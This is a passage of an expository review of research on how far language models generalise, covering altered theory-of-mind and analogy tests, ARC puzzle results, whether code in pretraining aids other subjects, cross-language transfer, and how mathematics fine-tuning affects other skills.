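Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than an average score suggests. If a machine answers a hundred problems like 5 × 5 correctly but fails completely at 213 × 261, nobody should conclude that it is 99% of the way to knowing multiplication. The analogy works if failing the altered stories shows that the model can't reason about beliefs. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) gives a reason to doubt this, because models did significantly better when the stories spelled out inferences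 that people make without being told. If a model answers correctly once the story adds that Sam can see the popcorn through the plastic, its problem was with transparent plastic rather than beliefs. It would still give bad answers about people in everyday situations, where nobody explains that transparent things are see-through.

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested reasoning models on new stories based on Ullman's changes, with two stories for each of seven changes. The stories were new because Ullman's own had been online since 2023. GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok 3 mini coped with most of the changes, including misleading labels that the character had written. Claude earned 10 of the 14 points with its reasoning switched on and 7 with it off.

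Almost every model still failed on two changes. One made the containers transparent, and the other put the object *on* a container instead of *in* it. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and while he is out Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look for the flower on the chest. But he would probably see it on the suitcase when he entered the room. Only GPT-5 got any credit on these two changes, with half marks for the transparent containers.

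De Haan and colleagues think people find these stories easy because they picture the room, which a model working in text can't readily do. That is plausible, but the evidence is only four stories, and Claude's answer is defensible if Adu walks straight to the chest without looking around. Larger tests point to a related problem. On one set of paraphrased stories, o1-preview was right about every false belief but only 36% of the true ones, while GPT-4o was right about 38.5% of the false beliefs and 80.5% of the true ones. o1-preview may have learned to treat this kind of story as a trick even when it isn't one.

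### The dispute over analogies

The strongest early case that language models could handle unfamiliar problems came from analogy problems. For example, if "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", then "i j k l" should change to "i j k m", because the last letter moves forward one place. Harder versions group letters together or change the first letter instead. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared GPT-3 with 57 students on a new set of these problems. GPT-3 did about as well as the students, without any training on the task.

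Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected that GPT-3 might be relying on its familiarity with the alphabet. In *Response* (2023), they shuffled the alphabet and made the letters move by larger steps. If the shuffled alphabet begins "d q m a t k" and "d q m" changes to "d q a", then "m a t" should change to "m a k". The analogy works the same way, but the model has never seen the sequence. GPT-3 struggled with these problems while people could still solve them, and Hodel and West concluded that the original claim might not be justified.

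In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the critics had misunderstood some of their materials and that language models could generalise to the altered problems. The two sides partly disagree about what the altered problems measure. To solve one, a model must find the pattern and keep track of positions in a list of letters it has just read. A model could be good at finding the pattern but bad at keeping track of positions.

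Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tried to separate these skills in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They tested people, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Like Wu's team, they first checked whether each model could name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet. The models coped less well than people with changes to the alphabet. GPT-4 could solve many analogies it had not seen, but it relied on the ordinary alphabet more than people did.

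### Puzzles with a new rule every time

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, goes further than changing one rule by giving every puzzle its own. Memorising old puzzles is therefore little help. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid.

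ConceptARC is an easier set of 480 puzzles in the same format, with 30 for each of 16 ideas, such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) found that people solved 91% and GPT-4 solved 25%. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored below 30% on 15 of the 16 ideas and 33% on the other. The benchmark's creators still called this impressive for a model not designed for such puzzles. GPT-4 received the grids as numbers while people saw them as pictures, so the comparison wasn't entirely fair. But GPT-4V, the version that accepted images, didn't reach human levels either.

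By 2025 the best reasoning models had caught up, at least when the grids were in text. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, found that OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% of the ConceptARC puzzles at the first attempt. People solved 73% at the first attempt. (The earlier figure of 91% probably allowed them more tries.)

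The team, which included Mitchell, also asked each model to state its rule. In one puzzle the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with a wrong or unintended rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure is less certain because the team couldn't classify 19% of the rules people gave. People also had no colour numbers to mislead them. Even so, o3's score overstates how often it found the intended rule.

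When the models had to read the grids as images, o3's score fell to 5.6%, or 29.2% if it could write and run Python code. With Python, it stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but often failed to produce the correct grid, so its score in this setting understates its grasp of the ideas.

Progress on Chollet's tests was just as fast. In late 2024, a preview version of o3 scored 76% on the original ARC at low effort and 88% at high effort. The average person scored 64% on a somewhat easier set. In 2025, Chollet and his colleagues, who now run the tests through an organisation called ARC Prize, released a harder version called ARC-AGI-2. The original is now called ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) states that each puzzle in the new set had been solved by at least two members of the public.

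### GPT-6 Astra and the importance of memory

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple turn-based games that come without instructions. A player must work out what the controls do and what the goal is, then reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, so a model that wins by trying everything scores poorly. ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who finished each level.

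OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score as 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with its standard set-up, where Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own way of handling long conversations. That second set-up carries the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

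A few weeks before the launch, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played in ARC Prize's set-up. The software threw away the model's reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again from little more than a list of its moves and some short notes. In long games, the software also deleted the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

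Astra's results fit this explanation. In the standard set-up, its score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. When it kept its reasoning, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, even with reasoning effort set to "none". Keeping the reasoning at maximum effort cut the cost of the test from about $26,000 to $17,000. Astra's lower scores in the standard set-up therefore come mostly from losing what it had already worked out, rather than from an inability to understand a new game.

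The higher score is the fairer comparison with people, because human players remember what they were thinking a move ago. By that measure Astra is well ahead, using fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The lower score still measures something useful. A person handing a game to a friend partway through would write down the rules and the plan, and a perfect note-taker would lose little by doing so, but Astra lost more than a third of its score. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under the standard conditions too.

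ARC Prize doesn't consider Astra's result proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. But the games are much further from familiar text than base-9 addition is, and Astra learned them in fewer moves than people needed. This is strong evidence against the view that language models can only repeat procedures from their training data.

### Which weaknesses lasted?

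Reasoning models have mostly overcome the failures that looked most damning in 2023. They can do rare versions of simple tasks, and they now outperform people on text versions of the puzzles that GPT-4 usually failed. Training models to write out and check their reasoning seems to have helped, since Claude also did better on the altered stories with reasoning turned on.

Models still favour the familiar, though less strongly. This happens when they must choose between a likely answer and a strange one, or when a story differs from a well-known test in only one detail. It also happens in longer answers that have to apply an unusual assumption throughout. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six models on open-ended "what if" questions, in which they had to trace the consequences of a changed premise. GPT-5.5, one of the two best, drifted away from the premise in 14.5% of its answers and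 left a gap in the chain of causes in 49.3%. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figures were 35.5% and 70.3%. These figures are less exact than the others because a missing step in an essay is harder to define than a wrong sum. They also don't include GPT-6 Astra.

The changed tasks suggest that GPT-4 had learned methods that went beyond the examples in its training data, as Microsoft's researchers believed, but often couldn't apply them without help in unusual conditions. Its scores on ordinary exams were therefore a poor guide to how it would do when the rules changed.

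## Does code in the training text make a model better at other subjects?

If a model can learn general methods from its training text, it might use a method from one subject in another. Researchers have studied this possibility most closely with computer code. Writing a program and doing a long calculation both require breaking a task into exact steps and keeping track of every quantity. A model trained on millions of programs might therefore reason better about subjects unrelated to programming.

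To test this, researchers pretrain several models that differ only in their mixture of text, and compare them on subjects other than programming. In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) did this in two ways. In their "competitive" setting, the total stays at 132 billion tokens and code replaces some of the English. In their "additive" setting, the English stays at 132 billion tokens and the code comes on top. If m is the share of code, the additive total is

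total tokens = 132 billion / (1 − m)

When half the tokens are code, the competitive model is trained on 66 billion tokens of English and 66 billion of code, while the additive model is trained on 132 billion of each. The competitive setting tests whether code is more useful than additional English when the total number of tokens is fixed, but a model may do badly because it was trained on too little English. The additive setting avoids that problem. To allow for its longer training, the team also trained models on the larger totals using English alone.

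OpenAI has kept GPT-4's training mixture secret and has not published an otherwise identical model trained without code, so GPT-4 can't be used for this comparison. The evidence comes from much smaller models.

### Where the belief came from

In a December 2022 essay on the origins of GPT-3's abilities, Yao Fu, Hao Peng and Tushar Khot speculated that training on code was partly why later versions of the model were better at reasoning step by step. The survey *If LLM Is the Wizard, Then Code Is the Wand* (January 2024) credited code with improving such reasoning on many ordinary language tasks. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) lists the usual explanations, which are that code is logically consistent, builds large structures out of small parts and is less ambiguous than ordinary language.

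The early evidence was weak because the models being compared differed in more than whether they were trained on code. Code Llama, for example, is Meta's Llama 2 with extra training on code, so any advantage over Llama 2 might come from the amount of training rather than the code. Petty and colleagues found a similar problem in a study that concluded that code improved legal and scientific reasoning. The study's model with code was trained on about 42 billion tokens, while the models without code were trained on about 26.5 billion.

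*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) made a fairer comparison by replacing part of the training text with Python code. Models with 4.2 billion weights trained on up to 50% Python did no worse on language tasks and much better on bAbI, a test of keeping track of changing situations. But on two rounds of a test of logical inference, the models scored about zero on a normalised scale with or without code, so their scores had little room to fall.

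### Small gains and some losses

Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) ran the largest early study, *To Code, or Not to Code?*, at the AI company Cohere. They pretrained 64 models with 470 million or 2.8 billion weights. In one experiment, they trained six of the smaller models on 200 billion tokens each, varying the share of code from 0% to 100%. They tested these six on factual questions and on reasoning in ordinary language, such as completing sentences and working out what a pronoun refers to.

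The model trained on 25% code did best at reasoning, scoring 3.4% higher than the model trained on none. This gain is relative, so a score of 50 would become 51.7. Reasoning held up until code made up 75% of the mixture, and with only code it fell by 18.3%. Factual knowledge declined from the start, by 3.4% at 25% code and 31% at 75%, as expected given that code contains few facts about subjects such as history.

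The study is better known for larger gains, of 8.2% in reasoning and 4.2% in knowledge. These came from a model that started on half code and half text and then continued on text with only 10% code. A model that read half code throughout gained just 3.2% in reasoning over one trained on text alone. Another model read 200 billion tokens of code, then 200 billion of text with 10% code, and gained 8.8%. It had read slightly more code in total than the half-and-half model, so the order seems to matter as well as the amount. (The effect of order on knowledge is less clear. One passage of the paper puts the mixed-start model 21% ahead of the code-first model, while other figures imply a gap of about 4%.)

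Petty and colleagues found a sharper division between tasks. They trained models with 374 million weights, five for each mixture of code and text, each from a different random starting point. One task was turning a sentence such as "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" into a formula recording who ate what and where it was. Some test sentences put familiar words or phrases in positions where the model hadn't seen them. In a version with simpler formulas, the trend line for accuracy on the harder sentences rose by about 15 percentage points between no code and all code.

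Code made the models better at working out which noun played which part in the sentence. It made almost no difference to whether their brackets balanced, so learning to close brackets from programs explains little of the improvement. Code also helped with arithmetic, especially on longer numbers, although in the competitive setting the benefit peaked when code made up 40% to 50% of the text.

However, more code made the models less accurate at turning active sentences into passive ones, judging what a speaker was implying, and answering general knowledge questions such as how many legs a horse has. These losses also appeared in the additive setting, where every model was trained on the same amount of English, so a shortage of English can't fully explain them. Some of the transfer from code was probably negative.

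Petty and colleagues concluded that code helped on balance, but the average change in their main statistical test was not statistically significant. The test did show that the tasks that benefited most improved by more than chance would explain, and that results became more uneven across tasks.

Neither study provides much evidence about a model the size of GPT-4. Even GPT-3 had about sixty times as many weights as the largest model in the Cohere study. VentureBeat quotes Aryabumi and colleagues as expecting their findings to hold for larger models because they held from 470 million to 2.8 billion weights. That is a reasonable guess, but the next large study got a different result with a different definition of code.

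### What counts as code?

A page on a programming forum might contain six lines of Python and three paragraphs explaining why they work. If researchers count the whole page as code, they may attribute to the Python something the model learned from the explanation.

The Cohere study hinted at this. Its code collection included markup languages such as HTML, the language of web pages, where the markup often surrounds ordinary prose. In a separate test, the team took a model trained only on code and replaced 15% of its training data with forum threads, discussions of software problems and notebooks that mix code with commentary. Reasoning improved by 6.3%, while programming got 9.4% worse.

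In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (May 2026), Zhao, Fang and colleagues sorted a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens into seven groups, including one for pure code and another for text that mixes code with explanation. The pure code consisted of working programs with comments and instructions removed. The team then compared a model trained on all seven groups with one trained without the pure code, increasing the other groups in proportion to replace it. Both models were trained on the mixed text, so any difference between them shows what programs add when a model already has the explanations.

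Including pure code in the training text made the model much better at programming, but lowered its mathematics scores by 14.4% on average. There was almost no difference on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The model with code scored 22.6% lower on the competition problems in MATH and 47.2% lower on OlympiadBench, which is harder still. It also did about 2% worse on two tests of everyday common sense.

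Removing the code made room for more of everything else, so the model without code trained on more mathematics. The result therefore doesn't show that training on code damages a model's mathematics. Zhao and colleagues rightly describe it as a trade-off under a fixed budget. They didn't test adding code while keeping the amount of mathematics the same, which could have shown whether code still did harm.

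The results for the hardest problems are also less consistent than the headline suggests. The team repeated the experiment with four smaller models. Two were mixtures of experts, like the main model, in which a router chooses a few of many small subnetworks for each token. The other two were ordinary "dense" models, which use all their weights for every token. The table gives their scores as percentages.

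| Smaller model | MATH500, with code | MATH500, without | OlympiadBench, with code | OlympiadBench, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts | 26.4 | 33.6 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| 16 experts | 24.0 | 27.0 | 14.2 | 10.8 |
| Dense, 5 billion weights | 38.0 | 45.4 | 15.6 | 12.9 |
| Dense, 1 billion weights | 22.8 | 25.6 | 4.2 | 0.6 |

All four scored higher without code on MATH500, a selection of problems from MATH, but higher with code on OlympiadBench, the opposite of the main model's result. Their overall mathematics scores were higher without code, mostly by a point or two. The evidence that programs compete with mathematics for space is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that they do the most damage on the hardest problems is weak.

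Removing the mathematics instead also gave mixed results. With mathematical text in its training data, the main model scored 37% higher on programming contest problems than without it, but 17% lower on CruxEval, which tests reasoning about what a program does. All four smaller models scored higher on CruxEval with mathematical text than without it.

Zhao and colleagues argue that the reasoning gains in earlier studies came from text that combines code or mathematics with explanation. They supported this with another experiment. They trained a simple classifier to tell code from ordinary web text, then used it to pick out the parts of their mathematics collection that were laid out most like code. They call these passages "cognitive scaffolds". An illustrative one asks for which whole numbers n the number n² + n + 1 divides n⁵ + n² + 1. It proceeds in labelled steps, first noting that

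n³ − 1 = (n − 1)(n² + n + 1)

so that n³ leaves a remainder of 1. This makes n⁵ equivalent to n² and reduces the problem to a much smaller one. When the team replaced some of the ordinary mathematical text with such passages, keeping the total amount of mathematics the same, the average mathematics score rose by 17.6%. Programming barely changed, and GSM8K fell by 6.3%.

This improvement in mathematics came from better mathematical text, so it isn't transfer between subjects. The selected passages were also about five times as long as typical MATH entries, so longer worked solutions may have helped as much as the layout. The team never ran the more direct test of removing the mixed text and keeping the pure code. Their explanation fits the Cohere result with forum threads and notebooks, but it remains an inference.

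Together, these studies don't support the idea that training on programs makes a model better at reasoning in general. Including some code in the training text seems to help small models with arithmetic and with tasks that need a precisely structured answer, but it also seems to reduce their factual knowledge. If GPT-4's training text included code with explanations, that may have helped it with other subjects.

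### Documents that teach a method

*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes models trained first on abstract sequences generated by simple algorithms, and then on ordinary text. These models learned language, code and mathematics better than models without this warm-up. The sequences contain no facts about any of these subjects, so the benefit must come from their structure. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that different kinds of sequence improved different skills, which suggests separate abilities more than a single improvement in reasoning.

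The warm-up is short, so it displaces little other text, and it comes first, like the code in Cohere's code-first model. This may explain why it helped even though pure code didn't help mathematics. A model may need only a small amount of such material to benefit from it.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) approached the question from the other end in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They took two finished Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and looked for the training documents behind particular answers. The influence of a document d on an answer a is roughly

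log p(a | training with d) − log p(a | training without d)

A score of 1 means that the document multiplied the answer's probability by about 2.7. Nobody can retrain a large model once for every document, so the team estimated how the model's weights would have differed without each one. They did this for 5 million documents and 80 questions per model, 40 factual and 40 on simple mathematics.

For factual questions, the models seemed to rely on documents that contained the answer. The answer appeared in the smaller model's 500 most influential documents for 55% of the questions, and in the larger model's for 30%, though the larger model was given more obscure questions. For mathematics, the figures were 7.4% and zero, even though the team found some of the answers elsewhere in the 5 million documents.

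The influential documents for mathematics instead tended to show a method. Several questions asked for the slope of a line through two points, which is

m = (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁)

One highly influential document was a JavaScript program that calculates a line's equation from two points. Another was a multiple-choice geometry question with the formula as its answer. For the larger model, documents that gave the method in code or mathematics appeared among the top 100 for all 20 slope questions. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with others that used different numbers.

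This is good evidence that a model can learn a method from a program and use it to answer a question in English. But the program and the question used the same method, and documents that influenced slope questions did not generally influence other kinds of mathematics in the same way, so the study doesn't show that code teaches reasoning in general. Material from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared among the most influential documents for mathematics about ten times as often as its share of the training data would predict, and other code appeared about twice as often as predicted. StackExchange answers often explain their code, which fits Zhao and colleagues' argument. Code was also overrepresented among the documents that made the models' answers *less* likely.

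The researchers acknowledge that the study covered only a small sample of the training text, and that rare documents outside the sample might have mattered more. They also acknowledge that the influence scores are estimates, and that they tested only simple mathematics that the models could already do reliably.

### From one language to another

Ruis and colleagues also noticed that the training documents that influenced a factual answer were often in another language, such as Spanish or Portuguese. The models had apparently learned a fact in one language and used it in another. This is probably the clearest kind of transfer in large language models, and there is some evidence of it in GPT-4.

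OpenAI used machine translation to put the MMLU exam questions into other languages. In 24 of the 26 languages tested, including Latvian, Welsh and Swahili, GPT-4 scored higher than the best earlier models had scored in English. There is far less writing about college chemistry or American foreign policy in Welsh than in English, so GPT-4 probably learned much of this material from English text, though we can't be certain without the training data. Machine translation may also have made the questions easier by leaving names and formulas unchanged, but a model still has to use them correctly.

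To see how this might work inside a network, researchers at Anthropic looked for "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how they asked the model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time and triggered a feature for largeness, which other parts of the network turned into a word in the right language. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in each language. This shows that the shared features affected the answer and weren't just active at the same time.

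The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. In a preliminary follow-up in *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) report that English and French versions of a paragraph overlapped more in the last sentence than in the first, perhaps because the model understood the text more fully by then. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages for *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, and also found very similar features across languages.

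Shared features help explain how a fact learned in English could be available in Welsh, but finding them in a trained model doesn't show when the model learned the fact or from which text. Anthropic's method also captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. And transfer between languages doesn't imply equally good transfer between subjects, because a concept such as "large" has a direct equivalent in each of these languages, while there is no such simple correspondence between a JavaScript function and a legal argument.

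Transfer can fail even between languages. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o gives results on translations of ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles. GPT-4 scored 89.7% in English and 83.5% in Swahili, but only 27% to 32% in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho and Yoruba, not much better than guessing among four options. Its ability to answer the questions in English did not carry over to those four languages, in which GPT-4o scored between 66% and 75%. *LAG-MMLU* (2025) found a similar but smaller gap in OpenAI's later model o1, which scored 92.8% on a selection of MMLU questions in English, 88.8% in Latvian and 70.8% in Giriama, a Kenyan language that no previous benchmark had covered.

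## Does a model trained to solve mathematics problems improve in other subjects?

Researchers can test transfer more directly after pretraining. They train the model further on one subject and compare its scores in another subject before and after.

Testing a model on other subjects before and after training it on mathematics is the cleanest available test of transfer, because differences in size, architecture or pretraining text can't explain a change in its scores. Researchers also don't have to remove other text to make room for the mathematics, which complicates experiments with code in pretraining. They usually choose mathematics because a program can check the answers.

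Many of these studies began with a base model, which is awkward at answering questions. Further training on any subject may teach such a model to finish its working and state an answer that marking software can read, so its score in law, for example, could rise even if it had learned nothing that helps with law. It is safer to start with a model that already answers questions properly.

### An audit of over 20 models

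Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested over 20 publicly available models that developers had fine-tuned for reasoning. They compared each model with its version before fine-tuning on three groups of tests: mathematics, other reasoning (programming, graduate-level science, planning and medical exams), and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions about a passage.

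To compare models, they defined a Transferability Index. For each test in a group, they took the gain relative to the starting score, then averaged these gains:

gain in group = average of (score after − score before) / score before

index for group = 100 × (gain in group) / (gain in mathematics)

An index of 50 means that a group's relative improvement was half that of mathematics. A negative index means that the group got worse while mathematics improved.

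The training method predicted the index better than the model's size or family did. On tasks that need little reasoning, all nine models in the main results trained by supervised fine-tuning had a negative index, from −3 to −166, while five of the six trained by reinforcement learning had a positive one. But on reasoning tasks outside mathematics, eight of the nine supervised models also had a positive index, so imitating worked solutions did help with some other subjects.

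However, seven of the nine supervised models began as versions that could already follow instructions, while all six models in the other group began as base models. A model that already follows instructions well can lose more from further training than a base model, which has more to gain. The audit alone therefore can't show that the training method caused the difference in results.

### One model, one set of problems, two methods

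Huan's team dealt with this by training copies of a single base model, Qwen3-14B-Base from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems.

For reinforcement learning, the model wrote 16 answers to each problem and a program checked the final result. A correct answer earned a reward R of 1 and a wrong one earned 0. The training signal for each answer was

A = (R − average reward of the 16) / (their standard deviation)

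If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The model learns from a signal for each answer rather than from worked solutions. The signal is about +1.7 for a right answer, which makes the model more likely to write something like it, and about −0.6 for a wrong one.

For supervised fine-tuning, the team had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, solve the problems and kept only the solutions with the right final answer. They then trained one copy of the smaller model to imitate long, exploratory solutions and another to imitate shorter ones.

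| Test | Before | Reinforcement learning | Supervised, long working | Supervised, short working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics competition) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 16.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 | 13.0 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 77.2 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 27.9 | 33.8 | 25.0 | 22.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
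| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 66.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised every score in the table. Supervised fine-tuning on long worked solutions did almost as well in mathematics and science, but it made the model worse at programming and much worse at all four tasks that need little reasoning.

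The index for reinforcement learning on those four tasks works out as follows. The relative gains on the four mathematics tests average

(3.285 + 3.086 + 0.454 + 0.211) / 4 = 1.759

and those on CoQA, MC-TACO, IFEval and HaluEval average

(1.820 + 0.093 + 0.012 + 0.140) / 4 = 0.516

so the index is 100 × 0.516 / 1.759, or about 29.3. Nearly all of that comes from CoQA, where the starting score was only 10%. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5. Dividing by the gain in mathematics causes trouble too. The copy that learned from short solutions has an index of −250 and the one that learned from long working has −41, although the first lost a smaller proportion of its scores (45% against 65%). It just gained very little in mathematics. The raw scores are a better guide than the index.

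Some of the raw scores are also misleading. HaluEval consists of yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would get about half of them right. The supervised model probably scored 2.3% because it rarely gave a readable "yes" or "no", not because it had forgotten the facts, though this still makes it less useful. On the planning test, scores rose from 10.7% to over 65% after each of the three kinds of training, and these gains are too similar to come mainly from better planning.

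### Why imitation might do more damage

Huan and colleagues think that supervised fine-tuning changes a model more than reinforcement learning does. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, so training strengthens what it already writes at least occasionally. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to reproduce another model's text, including wording it would hardly ever produce on its own.

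They measured how far each model's predictions had moved with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In its standard form, if the base model gave token t a probability of q(t) and the trained model gives it p(t), the divergence is

D = sum over all tokens t of p(t) × ln(p(t) / q(t))

If two words were equally likely before training, a shift to 60–40 gives a KL divergence of about 0.02, and a shift to 90–10 gives about 0.37. On instruction-following prompts, the average divergence was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after supervised fine-tuning on short solutions. On MATH500, the averages were 0.084 and 0.372, respectively.

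For example, when the models were asked to write a resignation email, only 14 tokens in the answer from the model trained by reinforcement learning differed in rank from the base model's preferences. The supervised model's answer had 158 such tokens, including many instances of "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which reflect the deliberation it had learned from mathematics problems.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The team used a learning rate (which controls how far each update moves the weights) 50 times as large for supervised fine-tuning as for reinforcement learning, which may account for some of the extra movement. Their measurements of the models' internal activity also fit the explanation poorly. On tasks that need little reasoning, activity shifted by similar amounts after reinforcement learning (36.9 units) and after supervised fine-tuning on long worked solutions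 (38.2 units), but the average scores were 53.2% and 21.1%. The copy trained on short solutions shifted three times as far but scored 29.0%, higher than the copy trained on long ones.

### Mathematics, programming and law

Other researchers got less encouraging results from reinforcement learning. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 existing models with the versions they started from on 16 benchmarks. On average, the models gained 2.87 percentage points in the subjects they had trained on and lost 3.19 in the others. A few large losses raise the average loss, but 12 of the 18 models got worse outside their training subjects.

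Models trained only on mathematics improved by 2.2 points in mathematics and 4.8 in programming, and those trained only on code improved by 9.5 points in programming and 15.4 in mathematics. On questions about law, finance, medicine and facts in tables, the scores of models trained on mathematics, code or both fell by 0.3 points. Hu's team argue that mathematics and programming both use reasoning in which each step follows from the last by definite rules. Legal questions depend more on knowledge of the world and may require weighing conflicting evidence or interpreting a long document.

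Researchers trained three copies of a small model, with 1.5 billion weights, on 40,000 problems each. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics but lost 1.8 overall in other subjects. It improved at programming but got clearly worse at knowledge-heavy subjects. The copy trained on knowledge-heavy questions improved at mathematics but got worse at knowledge-heavy questions, perhaps because these cover medicine, law and finance, which have little in common.

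This small model had already learned to write long worked solutions by imitating DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model. It therefore had less to gain from learning to reason before answering, which may be why its results look worse than those of Huan's base model. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training on a model from Meta's Llama family, its scores rose by 1.4 points outside mathematics, compared with 6.5 points in mathematics.

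The link between mathematics and programming isn't dependable either. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained the base and Instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 mathematics problems. The Instruct version had already learned to follow instructions.

| Test | Base, before | Base, after | Instruct, before | Instruct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 70.1 | 82.0 | 82.9 | 78.1 |
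| MBPP (programming) | 64.8 | 39.2 | 62.8 | 53.6 |
| Knights and knaves (logic) | 17.9 | 26.7 | 10.1 | 25.0 |
| Zebra puzzles (logic) | 0.3 | 21.5 | 31.5 | 29.7 |

The team concluded that training on mathematics improves puzzle solving and harms programming. This holds for both versions when the scores in each pair of tests are averaged. But HumanEval and MBPP both require short Python functions, and in the same model one score rose by 12 points while the other fell by 26. A general loss of programming ability wouldn't produce opposite changes on such similar tests. The two tests use different prompts, and the team found that a mismatch between the prompt formats in training and testing could severely reduce scores, so format probably explains part of the drop.

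Learning the answer format may also explain the improvement on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. Training the base model on *code* raised its score to 31.2%, close to the Instruct version's starting score. The base model was probably better at these puzzles than its initial score of 0.3% and needed only to learn how to present an answer. The improvement on knights and knaves, puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, is better evidence of transfer because the Instruct version improved too.

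Narrow training did the most harm. When the base model was trained only on a number game, in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target, its average programming score fell from 67.5% to 29.6%. Training on harder mathematics problems can also lower scores in other subjects. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model trained on a difficult selection of mathematics problems scored 5.9 points higher on AIME 2024 than one trained on a mixture of difficulties, but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, a programming test.

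### Subjects that gain from anything, and subjects that don't

Cheng and Hao's team also compared six subjects under equal conditions. They trained separate copies of two base models, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, on 3,000 examples from a single subject: mathematics, programming, science, logic, "simulation" (predicting what a program does without running it) or questions about tables. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science after training on almost any of the six subjects, but hardly improved at logic, simulation or tables unless they trained on examples of the same kind. Training on other subjects raised scores more on easy tests such as MATH500 than on hard ones such as AIME 2024.

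Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found much the same with a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and 5,000 problems per subject. Training on mathematics raised the model's MATH500 score by 26 points, training on logic raised it by 24, science by 21 and puzzles by 18. But training on mathematics raised its logic score only from 21% to 30%, while training on logic raised it to 98%.

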